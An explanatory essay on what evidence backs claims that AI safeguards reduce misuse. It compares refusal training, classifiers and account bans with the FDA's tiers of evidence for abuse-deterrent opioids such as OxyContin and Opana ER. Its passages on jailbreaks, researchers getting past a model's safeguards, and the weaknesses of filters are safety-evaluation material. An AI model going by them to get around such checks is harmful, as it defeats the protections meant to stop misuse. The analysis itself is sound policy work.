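# What evidence should back a claim that an AI safety mitigation reduces misuse

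## Abuse-deterrent pills, AI safeguards and the claims made for them

Companies that sell access to AI models use safeguards to try to stop people from using the models for harm, such as writing scam messages, breaking into computer networks or working on biological weapons. The companies also make public claims about how well these safeguards work. Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls. When it brought the model back, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several safety mechanisms together make the model "very difficult to misuse". OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than earlier ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a safeguard.

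If a company goes further and claims that its safeguard reduces misuse, what would have to be true for that claim to hold, and who could check it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent years on a closely related question. Drug makers redesigned opioid painkillers to make the tablets harder to crush, snort or inject, and wanted to claim that the new tablets reduce abuse. The FDA had to decide which studies would justify which statements on the label, and settled on four categories of study, three conducted before a drug goes on sale and one after.

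*Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the FDA's guidance for drug makers, defines "abuse" as deliberate non-medical use of a drug for its effect on mind or body, and "misuse" as taking a drug for a medical purpose but in the wrong way. AI companies use "misuse" to mean any harmful use of a model by a person, which is closer to the FDA's "abuse".

### What changed in OxyContin

OxyContin is Purdue Pharma's brand of extended-release tablets of oxycodone, an opioid. The FDA approved it in December 1995 for pain that needs treatment around the clock. Each tablet has to hold a large amount of oxycodone because it releases the drug slowly over many hours, as the American College of Physicians' publication I.M. Matters (2010) explained. Crushing an original tablet destroyed the slow release and made a dose meant for many hours available all at once. People did this for a stronger high, but faster release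 also raises the risk of overdose and death (FDA, 2013).

The FDA approved a new version in April 2010, and Purdue stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies that August. The new tablet contains the same opioid, and a patient who takes it as directed absorbs the drug in essentially the same way. The difference is an inactive polymer, polyethylene oxide, which according to the medical news site MDedge makes the tablet harder and more resistant to crushing, and turns it into a gel or glue-like substance when wet. The hardness hinders snorting, which requires a powder, and the gel hinders injection, which requires a thin liquid.

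Neither deters a person from swallowing several whole tablets, which the FDA calls the most common form of abuse. An opioid painkiller must eventually release its opioid inside the patient, so some abuse may always remain possible. The agency therefore calls these formulations abuse-deterrent rather than abuse-proof. Its definition covers properties that "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". It also ties deterrence to the route of abuse, meaning how a person takes the drug to get high. A tablet can deter injection without deterring abuse by swallowing.

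### How AI safeguards work

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes system safeguards from access safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, keep harmful answers from people who already have access to a model. Access safeguards, such as account bans, block a person's access to the model altogether.

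Before releasing a model, developers train it by rewarding it for answering harmless requests and declining harmful ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI described a weakness of this training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The model learns to react to the apparent intent of a request, so it may decline one wording and answer another that asks for the same information. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a reward that depends on the answer. A grading model gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A plainly dangerous answer (*s* = 0) earns nothing, however helpful it is. In an invented example, a detailed but partly unsafe answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 earns 0.45, while a general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model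 toward the overview.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. To build one, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write rules that separate permitted content from blocked content, produce training examples from the rules, train the filter on those examples and then test it. When the filter flags an exchange, the system sends the user's request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Filters sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives), and in biology the two kinds of request can look much alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic chose to block some requests that are very likely harmless so that the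 filter would miss fewer harmful ones. Filters also use computing power, because they have to run on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design that reduces this by running a check that needs little computing power on all traffic, and a more accurate check that needs more on only the exchanges the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check, since a flag there only leads to the second.

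Companies ban accounts after misuse has occurred, by searching their records for patterns of it, sometimes on a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation, prompted by a lead from WhatsApp, into a group based in Cambodia. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure is not a count of dangerous users alone, because the company also acts against accounts that breach its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. People can also return after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes the case of an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had resumed after an earlier disruption.

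### Four claims of rising strength

"Our safeguard reduces misuse" can stand for at least four different claims, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest is a property claim, which is a claim that the product has a certain feature. The FDA stated in 2013 that the reformulated tablet is harder to crush, break or dissolve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the share of requests that Astra refuses on a set of cyber jailbreak tests. Anyone with the product and a suitable test can check a claim like this, and some outsiders do so with AI models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

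An expectation claim adds a forecast that the property will deter people. In its 2010 announcement, reproduced in Fierce Pharma's *FDA Approves New Formulation for OxyContin*, the FDA said the new tablet "will likely result in less abuse by snorting or injection". OpenAI also made a forecast when it wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. To check a forecast, an outsider needs the test results and some knowledge of how people take the drug or use the model, how much effort they will spend, and what else they can get.

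The next claim is product-level reduction, which means that the change caused misuse of the product to fall. The FDA has drafted sample label wording for a drug that meets this standard, with data that "demonstrated a reduction in the abuse of Tradename in the community setting". The equivalent claim for AI would be that fewer attackers got real help from Fable 5 with its new filter than would have with the old one. This is harder to check for AI than for drugs. Poison centers and treatment clinics see part of the abuse of a tablet and can count it without the manufacturer's permission, whereas the company that runs a chatbot holds most of the records of what people asked it.

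The strongest claim is overall reduction, meaning that total harm fell, whatever product people used. For opioids, that means fewer overdoses and deaths across all opioids, including heroin. For AI, it could mean fewer scam victims or fewer successful break-ins, regardless of which model, if any, the criminals used. No single company has the data to show this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks.

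Each of these claims can be true while the next one up is false. For example, a product can have a deterrent property that doesn't justify an expectation of less abuse. The FDA points out that people who abuse tablets combining a fast-acting opioid with acetaminophen mostly swallow them, so a version that nobody could snort might not change overall abuse of the product much. Similarly, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter against it. But Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. If that is right, the new filter can do everything Anthropic says it does and still give little reason to expect fewer attacks, because an attacker could get the same help from other models.

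A well-founded prediction that a safeguard will reduce misuse can still turn out wrong. In 2010, FDA officials predicted that the new tablet would reduce snorting and injection, while Purdue itself said that no evidence yet showed it to be effective in preventing misuse, diversion or addiction, as Pharmacy Times reported. The officials were reasoning from the tablet's properties, and nobody had yet observed what people would do with it. Safeguards can also become less effective as people adapt. The FDA warns that abusers may in time overcome a deterrent technology, and that it may then require a new label. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap" in AI, meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world risk.

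Finally, a change can reduce abuse of one product without reducing abuse overall, because the people it blocks may move to another product or another route, which may be worse. The FDA gives the example of a product that deters snorting but not injection. Some users may switch to injecting, which spreads infectious disease. When an FDA advisory committee voted on reformulated OxyContin in 2020, most members accepted that it had reduced snorting and injection, but not that it had reduced overall opioid abuse or overdose.

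### Numerator, denominator, comparator, substitution

The apparent effect of an abuse-deterrent pill can depend heavily on how one counts abuse. Suppose doctors in a town of 100,000 people prescribe two opioid tablets, A and B. The maker of A replaces it with an abuse-deterrent version, while the maker of B changes nothing. Each person in the table abuses only one drug.

| | Year before | Year after |
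| --- | --- | --- |
| People who abuse A | 200 | 120 |
| Prescriptions for A | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Abusers per 1,000 prescriptions of A | 20 | 15 |
| People who abuse B | 100 | 90 |
| Prescriptions for B | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Abusers per 1,000 prescriptions of B | 20 | 18 |
| People who use heroin | 100 | 190 |
| All three groups together | 400 | 400 |

The numerator is the count of the outcome of interest, here the number of people who abuse A, which fell from 200 to 120, or by 40 percent. The denominator is the number that count is divided by, such as residents or prescriptions. Abuse per resident also fell by 40 percent, since the town did not grow. Abuse per prescription fell by only 25 percent, because doctors also prescribed less of A, which left less of it to abuse. Both figures are correct, and the FDA asks for both kinds, with prescriptions and individual tablets as separate denominators.

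B is the comparator, a similar product whose tablet did not change. Its rate still fell by 10 percent, so something else in the town must have lowered it, perhaps a police campaign or a new treatment clinic. If A's rate had also fallen by 10 percent, it would have dropped from 20 to 18. It dropped to 15, so one can plausibly credit the new tablet only with the fall from 18 to 15, about a sixth. Even this estimate is uncertain, because some former users of A may have switched to B, which would have raised B's rate and made A look better by comparison.

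People may also substitute one drug for another. In the town, the number of people abusing A fell by 80 and the number abusing B fell by 10, but the number abusing heroin rose by 90. The maker of A can truthfully report less abuse of its product, even though as many people in the town abuse opioids as before. If heroin kills more of them than the tablets did, total harm went up.

All four terms carry over to AI, though the numerator is harder to measure. A company can count only the harmful exchanges it detects, so a better filter may raise the count while actual misuse stays level. The denominator might be all exchanges or all active accounts, and if it grows faster than the count, the rate will fall even as the count rises. A comparator could be a similar model without the new filter, over the same months. On substitution, OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that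 threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. A scammer blocked by one company can switch to another company's model, and the first company will then record less misuse even if the scammer cheats as many people as before.

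## How the FDA ranked the evidence and worded the labels

The original OxyContin label made a claim about abuse fifteen years before Purdue changed the tablet. Stanley (2019), a lawyer for Richard Sackler, whose family owned Purdue, filed a copy of that label, dated December 5, 1995, with the *Declaration of Christopher J. Stanley*. The label's section on abuse first warns that OxyContin has "an abuse liability similar to morphine", meaning a similar tendency to attract abuse. Two sentences later, it states that delayed absorption, which OxyContin tablets provide, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

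### The sentence on the 1995 label

No clinical study of OxyContin supported that sentence. In its *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) with federal prosecutors in Virginia, the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, admitted that it had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less subject to abuse than other painkillers, and had given the FDA none. An FDA medical officer who reviewed the safety data in October 1995 concluded that the drug was about as good as fast-acting oxycodone, and added, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

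Purdue and the FDA did have a theory. A drug tends to be more rewarding the faster its level in the blood rises, so a tablet that releases its opioid over many hours should give less of a high. Jenkins (2002), who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D* that the agency had believed this about OxyContin when it approved the drug. There was also a precedent in MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet that Purdue had sold for many years without significant reports of abuse. Purdue Pharma (2017) later defended the sentence with a list of published studies, one of which had found less abuse liability in a slow-release version of the sedative alprazolam than in the fast version. The FDA still accepts the general idea, and its 2015 guidance cites one of the papers on Purdue's list.

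In 2002, Jenkins stated a condition of the theory that the 1995 sentence left out. The drug enters the blood slowly "when taken properly", which excludes crushing the tablet. The FDA knew in 1995 that crushing and injecting OxyContin could kill, and the label warned against it, but according to Jenkins, nobody suggested that the practice would become widespread. The reasoning therefore applied only to people who swallow the tablet whole, but the claim was about abuse, which often starts with crushing it.

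It is still unclear who wrote the sentence. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017), which draws on court records from West Virginia, reports that the sentence is missing from a draft label of December 1994 but present in a draft that Purdue sent to the FDA in August 1995. Between those dates, Purdue received a report on focus groups with about 40 doctors. It advised that studies showing lower abuse potential could win over doctors who hesitated to prescribe the drug for non-cancer pain. Purdue did not run such studies before the launch. The company maintains that the FDA suggested the sentence and that the focus groups had no influence on it. Robert Reder, a Purdue executive who worked on the label, acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, but thought he had done so while on the phone with the FDA. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review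 and later took a job at Purdue, called the sentence "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs" and did not remember who wrote it.

The sentence was weak if read literally, because "believed" does not mean that anyone had shown a result, and "a drug" need not mean OxyContin. But Purdue supervisors told sales representatives to use the sentence, and some representatives told doctors it meant that OxyContin caused no euphoria, had less potential for addiction and could help them "weed out" addicts. Some also said that oxycodone was harder to extract from the tablet for injection. Purdue's own study had found that an abuser could extract about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a crushed 10-milligram tablet.

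By March 2000, reports of abuse had reached supervisors in different parts of Purdue. That November, the company added the words "when used properly for the management of pain" to the sentence. The addition made the sentence logically sound, but its claim about abuse now covered only people who were not abusing the drug. In July 2001, the FDA approved a new label that omitted the sentence and carried a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

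In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Misbranding means selling a drug with false or misleading labeling. The company agreed to pay $600 million, of which only $500,000 was the criminal fine. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and agreed to pay a combined $34.5 million. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al*, Judge Jones accepted the pleas and imposed no prison terms because the government had not proved that the executives knew of the wrongdoing. Where the case involved the 1995 label sentence, whose wording the FDA had approved, the offense was what sales staff told doctors the sentence meant.

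### Four categories of evidence

Twenty years later, a company had to do much more to get a comparable sentence. In its 2015 guidance, which is not legally binding, the FDA sorts the evidence into numbered categories. For Category 1, laboratory staff try to defeat the tablet with household tools and common solvents. For Category 2, researchers measure how fast and how high opioid levels rise in the blood of volunteers who take intact and tampered-with tablets. For Category 3, recreational opioid users rate how much they like the drug without knowing which version they took.

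Each stage shapes the next. Laboratory tests identify the kind of tampering that releases the most opioid, and the volunteer studies then use that method. If tampering leaves the blood levels unchanged, the company may not need a liking trial for that route of abuse.

Companies run Category 4 studies after launch to find out whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death have fallen. The FDA wants several formal studies, with the hypothesis and main comparators chosen before anyone collects data and results that apply to the whole country. Companies may also submit supportive information, such as street prices or online posts about the drug. It adds context but cannot replace a formal study.

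The FDA declines to say how large a reduction must be to count as "meaningful". It reasons that the reduction a study can detect may change as more abuse-deterrent drugs reach the market, so a result that is meaningful in one year may not be in another. It has no fixed number for the liking trials either, and decides case by case on "the totality of the evidence". This is a reasonable way to handle a young science, but it means that a company can't know in advance whether it will pass, and that outsiders have no stated rule for checking the agency's verdict.

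Under the FDA's guidance, a company can generally show deterrence only by comparing its product with another, and which product it uses depends on what is already for sale. The first deterrent version of an opioid is compared with the ordinary tablet. Once the FDA has approved a version whose label claims deterrence, the next company has to test its tablet against that one. If the new tablet is easier to abuse, it may get no deterrence claim, even if it is much harder to abuse than the ordinary tablet.

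### From "expected to deter" to a demonstrated reduction

The guidance includes sample label texts for a drug called "Tradename". They show how much a company may claim on each body of evidence.

| Evidence in the FDA's example | Claim on the label | Required caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory tests (Category 1) | Properties "expected to deter intravenous abuse" | Abuse by mouth and nose is still possible |
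| Laboratory tests and blood-level studies (1 and 2) | Properties "expected to deter oral, nasal and intravenous abuse" | Abuse of the intact product by mouth is still possible |
| Blood-level studies and liking trials (2 and 3), for a tablet that releases an opioid blocker when crushed | Properties "expected to deter abuse" by mouth, nose and injection | Abuse by all these routes is still possible |
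| Studies after sale (4), plus some or all of the earlier categories | Data "demonstrated a reduction in the abuse of Tradename" in the community | Abuse by snorting or injection is still possible, and the tablet does not deter swallowing it whole |

The first three claims all use the word "expected". Stronger evidence from before the sale can let a company list more routes of abuse on its label, but to say "demonstrated" it needs data on what people did once they could get the drug. Even this top claim covers only a product-level reduction, because the comparison is with the period when only non-deterrent versions of the same opioid were available. None of the sample text claims an overall reduction in abuse.

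The first three texts also need a sentence saying that laboratory and clinical data may not fully predict abuse after approval. The FDA included this caveat because, as it admits in the guidance, it has "limited data" connecting the results of premarket studies with abuse or its consequences after approval. At the end of the guidance, it asks for research on how blood levels relate to liking scores and how liking scores relate to abuse in the community. Without those links, nobody can say how much abuse a given drop in liking scores would prevent.

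A claim that used "expected" in 2015 is therefore still a forecast, as the claim that used "believed" was in 1995. The newer kind of claim is otherwise much better. Researchers have tried to defeat the actual tablet, the claim is limited to specific routes of abuse, and the FDA requires every company that makes such a claim to study the drug after it goes on sale. If those studies fail to confirm a reduction, or show people moving to a more dangerous route, the FDA may have the label revised.

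A drug designed to deter abuse can also go on sale without a claim that it reduces abuse. One example is Oxecta, a fast-acting oxycodone tablet included in a timeline by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2016). An advisory committee had voted against an earlier version because it considered the added niacin too weak a deterrent. The maker removed the niacin, renamed the drug and won approval without another committee review. Pfizer, which sold the drug, then stated that there was "no evidence that Oxecta has a reduced abuse liability" compared with immediate-release oxycodone.

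### The 2009 vote and OxyContin's 2013 label

The FDA made its best-known decisions before it finished the guidance. *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, testimony by Wolfe (2020) of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the agency's internal review of Purdue's first application for the new OxyContin. The reviewers objected to the poor quality of the studies behind the proposed label claims. They also objected to Purdue's plan to sell the two strongest tablets in the old form under the same name as the new ones, because prescribers might assume those tablets were deterrent too.

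Purdue came back with new data, and two advisory committees met in September 2009. According to the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Anesthetic Life Support Drugs Advisory Committee* (2009), the members agreed that Purdue had adequately described the tablet's physical properties, though many complained about the lack of detail. Several said they had too little data to judge whether the change made the drug safer overall. The committees voted 14 to 4 for approval, with one abstention, because the new tablet might benefit "a small subset of patients".

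Along with their vote, many members called for Purdue to run safety studies after the launch, and the committee "strongly urged" the FDA to make sure that the company did not misrepresent the gains in tamper resistance to the public. The 2007 guilty plea made this a concrete worry. The FDA did require an epidemiological study of whether the new formulation reduced misuse, abuse and their consequences in the community.

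The FDA approved the label claim on April 16, 2013. The new label describes properties "expected to make abuse via injection difficult", according to Citeline's *OxyContin Revised Labeling Expects Less Abuse Via Injection, Snorting*. That wording is one step short of claiming a demonstrated reduction. The FDA's announcement added that it expected the same properties to reduce snorting. Purdue had submitted a trial in which recreational opioid users snorted crushed old and new tablets. The FDA also had postmarketing data, because the new tablet had been on sale for more than two years. But the label included only the laboratory and liking studies, according to Citeline's *OxyContin’s Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*.

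On the same day, the FDA ruled that the original OxyContin had left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, since it treated pain as well as the new version but was easier to abuse in certain ways. Generic makers could therefore no longer copy the old tablet, whose patent protection ended that day. The ruling was probably worth more to Purdue than the label wording. Marketplace put total OxyContin sales from 1996 to 2017 at over $35 billion, which gives some idea of what generic competition might have cost the company.

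### Why the FDA rejected Opana ER's 79 percent

Endo Pharmaceuticals wanted the same outcome for Opana ER, its slow-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone. The FDA approved a crush-resistant version in December 2011, but without a deterrence claim, because it judged that the data did not support one (FDA slides, 2017). Endo replaced the old tablet in early 2012. In August 2012, it asked the FDA to rule that the old version had left the market for safety reasons, to refuse new generics of it and to withdraw approval of the existing ones.

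Endo's most striking figure was a 79 percent lower rate of abuse for the new tablet. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, the figure compares past-month abuse per 100,000 prescriptions of new Opana ER with the same rate for generic slow-release oxymorphone that did not resist crushing.

The FDA denied Endo's petition on May 10, 2013, less than four weeks after the OxyContin decision. It also refused a separate application to add deterrence wording to the label, as BioCentury's *FDA denies Endo petition* reported. Part of the reason was that the new tablet could still be tampered with, according to the agency's letter, which Karst (2013) quoted at length in *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons*. The tablet resisted crushing better than the old one, but people could still cut, grind or chew it and release the opioid all at once, and they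 could prepare it for snorting with common tools. Some data even suggested that it was easier to prepare for injection than the old version, and later outbreaks among people who injected Opana ER supported that concern.

The other part was the abuse data, which the FDA called preliminary and inconclusive. Gaffney (2013), in *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller*, listed the defects the agency named:

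- The sample was small, so a handful of cases could move the rate a long way.
- The data misclassified which drug people had taken. If someone abuses a generic and the study records Opana ER, or the reverse, the case counts against the wrong product.
- The baseline abuse rate was "possibly artificially elevated", and almost any later figure looks good next to an unusually high starting point.

Even with perfect data, a figure like Endo's could come from substitution alone. Suppose the old tablet has 100,000 prescriptions a year and 92 people abuse it. The new tablet then replaces it for 80,000 of those prescriptions, and a crushable generic replaces it for the other 20,000. Fifty of the 92 people switch to the generic because they can crush it, and 42 stay with the brand. The new tablet now has 52.5 abusers per 100,000 prescriptions and the generic has 250. The new tablet's rate is 79 percent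 lower than the generic's, but just as many people abuse oxymorphone as before. Generics are a legitimate comparator, and the FDA's later guidance calls for them. But it also calls for comparison with the old branded version and for abuse rates from before and after the change, which would reveal a switch like this one.

The OxyContin decision rested on stronger evidence of every kind. In the Opana letter, the FDA said that laboratory tests, blood levels, trials of how much users liked the drug, and postmarketing data together showed that old OxyContin was easier to abuse by snorting than the new version. The FDA had therefore used the postmarketing data to help keep generics off the market, but had not included those data on the label.

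Opana ER brought in $384 million in 2011, according to GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics* (2013), and Endo estimated that the refusal could cost it up to $120 million in sales in 2013. Endo predicted a significant increase in prescription drug abuse if crushable generics stayed on sale. The argument has some force despite Endo's commercial motive, because people who want to crush tablets will buy the generics, but it works only if the new tablet is harder to abuse, which Endo had failed to establish. Harold Rogers, the congressman who chaired the committee responsible for the FDA's budget, also criticized the decision. Gaffney points to another difference, which the FDA did not cite. Generics of Opana ER were already on the market, so a ruling for Endo would have taken products away from patients.

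### What prescribers took the term to mean

Careful label wording helps only if doctors understand it. The FDA's briefing document for a 2020 meeting on OxyContin included a survey of 320 physicians, dentists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had each prescribed opioids to at least five people in the previous month. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), nearly half wrongly thought that abuse-deterrent formulations had been proven to reduce abuse by mouth, or that they were less addictive. Only a third knew that they are as addictive as other opioids.

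The newsletter is not a neutral source, since it belongs to Public Citizen, which testified against Purdue's data at that meeting, and 320 people is a modest sample. The errors are still informative, because these tablets do not deter abuse by swallowing and the FDA's sample texts end with a caveat about it. Either many prescribers had not read the caveats or the name had made a stronger impression. At least two physicians at the meeting urged the FDA to drop "abuse-deterrent" from labels. One proposed saying only that the tablet contains materials that make it hard to powder or dissolve, which would be a property claim.

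The FDA has kept the term, although it wants to evaluate how these features are named. Its web page *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* includes the rule: "Absent sufficient science, there can be no claim of abuse deterrence." In May 2026, four branded drugs (OxyContin, Hysingla ER, Xtampza ER and RoxyBond) and one generic version of Hysingla ER had abuse-deterrent labels, according to Pharma Now's *FDA Advances Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Framework, Setting Labeling Bar for Generic Manufacturers* (2026). An earlier FDA document had put the number at ten. According to Wolfe's figures, abuse-deterrent opioids peaked at 2.2 percent of US opioid prescriptions in 2011 and made up 1.8 percent in 2019.

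## Laboratory tests and volunteer trials of reformulated opioids

The three kinds of study the FDA wants before a launch all take place in laboratories and clinics, where researchers choose the tool, the dose and the user. This control makes the results easier to interpret, but it also excludes most of the factors that determine whether people abuse a drug.

### The effort needed to defeat a tablet

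A Category 1 test is meant to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the tablet. The FDA advises companies to try both simple and sophisticated methods, and to stop once a method succeeds. Staff do the same to a comparator tablet. The agency also suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the tablet.

Some experts want people who abuse opioids to do the tampering themselves. *Research design considerations for clinical studies of abuse-deterrent opioid analgesics* (Turk, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) sets out the recommendations of a meeting of academics, officials and drug companies. It describes "kitchen chemistry" studies, in which these people receive the tablet and some basic supplies. Researchers watch them and record how many steps they need, how long they take and how much opioid they recover. The results usually stay secret because they could help others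 tamper with the tablets.

Labels are also vague. According to the OxyContin label, the new tablet resists tampering better than the original, but the label doesn't name the tools or solvents used in the tests. Readers can't check the results, but the FDA can. Its laboratories repeated some of the manufacturer's tests on a later tablet called MNK-812. In *MNK-812 Introduction and Overview* (2018), Nadel and other FDA staff reported that their results generally agreed with the company's, but that the agency and the company interpreted them differently. Measuring how much opioid comes out of a tablet doesn't establish whether that amount would deter people from misusing it.

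Laboratory results matter most for injection, because it may be unsafe to inject volunteers with material from a crushed tablet. The claim that OxyContin deters injection is based on laboratory tests alone. Embeda is a morphine capsule that releases an opioid blocker when crushed. To test it, researchers injected volunteers with a mixture of the two drugs instead of crushed capsule material. The trial showed evidence of deterrence, but the FDA (2018) told its advisers that data from after the launch would be needed to know whether this predicted less injecting.

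### The rise of the opioid in the blood

Category 2 studies measure how high and how fast the opioid's level in the blood rises, and how much is absorbed in total. Healthy people can take part if they also receive naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects. For snorting studies, the FDA wants only people who have snorted opioids before.

A deterrent tablet should lower and delay the peak level of the drug in the blood. In *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* (2018), Webster, Pantaleon and colleagues had volunteers snort two kinds of crushed slow-release morphine tablets. Morphine in blood plasma peaked at 26.2 nanograms per milliliter with the deterrent version and 49.5 with the ordinary one.

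Purdue's trial of snorted OxyContin gave a similar result. Harris, Perrino and colleagues (2013), in *Abuse Potential, Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, and Safety of Intranasally Administered Crushed Oxycodone HCl*, reported an average peak of 29.4 for the reformulated tablet and 59.6 for the original. The median time to the peak was about two hours for the reformulated tablet and one hour for the original. They also divided each volunteer's peak by the time taken to reach it. This "abuse quotient" was about five times higher for the original, but it varied so much between volunteers that the ratio is imprecise. The total amount of oxycodone absorbed was similar for both tablets, so crushing the new tablet still delivered the drug, but more slowly.

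Blood levels don't measure how well a tablet deters people by being unpleasant. MNK-812, a fast-acting oxycodone tablet, relies mainly on ingredients that irritate the nose to deter snorting. When volunteers snorted it, their blood oxycodone peaked at 55.0 nanograms per milliliter, against 55.7 for ordinary oxycodone. But they rated the difficulty of snorting it at 84 on a scale where 100 means "very difficult", against 11 for the ordinary drug.

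### Liking trials

For most of the history of opioid testing, researchers have looked for a measurement they could take in a clinic and use as a proxy for abuse outside it. In the 1930s, according to *Core outcome measures for opioid abuse liability laboratory assessment studies in humans* (Comer, Zacny and colleagues, 2012), researchers in Lexington, Kentucky, judged a new opioid's potential for abuse by whether it prevented or relieved withdrawal in people dependent on morphine, and did not consider how the drug felt. Later work showed that experienced users could tell morphine from a placebo and liked it more as the dose rose, and liking gradually became the standard measure.

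A Category 3 trial is normally a blinded crossover trial. Each volunteer takes every treatment in random order, with a break between treatments, and neither the volunteer nor the staff should know which treatment is being given. The treatments include the new tablet, a comparator known to be attractive and a placebo. Several times after each dose, the volunteer marks a line from 0 (strong disliking) to 100 (strong liking), where 50 is neutral. The main result is the highest mark each volunteer gives each treatment.

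To pass screening, volunteers need experience with the route of administration under study, and they should generally not be physically dependent on opioids, because tolerance could make a strong drug feel weak. They also have to show that they can feel the difference between the opioid and a placebo. In the OxyContin trial, candidates snorted oxycodone powder on one day and a placebo on another. One way to qualify was to rate the oxycodone at least 15 points higher than the placebo for liking and at least 30 points higher for feeling high. Without this test, a trial could enroll too many people who respond weakly to any drug, which would make an easily abused tablet look safe.

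The main test in the FDA's guidance requires more than a lower score. Let *C* be the comparator's average peak liking and *T* the new tablet's. Before the trial, the company chooses a share δ between 0 and 1, and it then has to show that

*C* − *T* > δ × (*C* − 50).

If the comparator scores 90 and δ is 0.25, the required gap is a quarter of 40, or 10 points. A measured gap of 12 would not be enough if its margin of error extended down to 8. The comparator must also score at least 15 points above the placebo, which confirms that the volunteers could feel the drug. The FDA sets no fixed value for δ, so a company can make the test easier by choosing a small one, although FDA staff can object.

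A second analysis looks at each person separately. If *c* is a volunteer's peak score for the comparator and *t* the score for the new tablet, then

percent reduction = (*c* − *t*) / (*c* − 50) × 100.

The FDA considered subtracting the volunteer's placebo score in the denominator instead of 50, but this gives odd results. Suppose two people both score the comparator at 90 and the new tablet at 70, but one scores the placebo at 50 and the other at 70. The placebo version would give the first person a reduction of 50 percent and the second a reduction of 100 percent, even though their opioid scores are identical. With 50 in the denominator, both get 50 percent. Placebo scores like the second person's do occur, as the FDA notes that about a tenth of volunteers still rate the placebo above 65 after screening.

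### The OxyContin snorting trial

Thirty recreational opioid users entered the trial at a clinic in Toronto, and 27 finished. Purdue funded the trial and employed several of the paper's authors. Each volunteer snorted five treatments at least 48 hours apart: the new tablet crushed finely, the new tablet crushed coarsely, the original crushed finely, pure oxycodone powder and a placebo. Each active dose contained 30 milligrams of oxycodone. The table compares the two finely crushed tablets, using scores from the OxyContin label and from Harris and colleagues.

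| Measure | Original | Reformulated | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak liking "at this moment" | 94.0 | 80.4 | 31% |
| Overall liking, rated 8 and 24 hours later | 87.4 | 69.7 | 47% |
| Willingness to take the drug again | 89.6 | 64.0 | 65% |
| Money the volunteer would give up for another dose | $27.95 | $17.01 | 39% |

The reductions in the first three rows use the FDA's formula, applied here to group averages. The original formulation's peak liking score was 94, which is 44 points above the neutral score of 50. The reformulated version scored 13.6 points lower, so the reduction is 13.6 / 44, or about 31 percent. Dividing by the full score of 94 would give only 14 percent. The FDA's method is more sensible because a drug that scores 50 already has no appeal, but the 31 percent figure depends on measuring from neutral.

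The estimate is also imprecise. The label gives standard errors of 2.7 and 3.9 points for the two averages. If the averages are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 23 points, or a reduction of roughly 10 to 50 percent. This calculation is rough because the same people rated both tablets, and an analysis that paired each person's ratings might give a narrower range.

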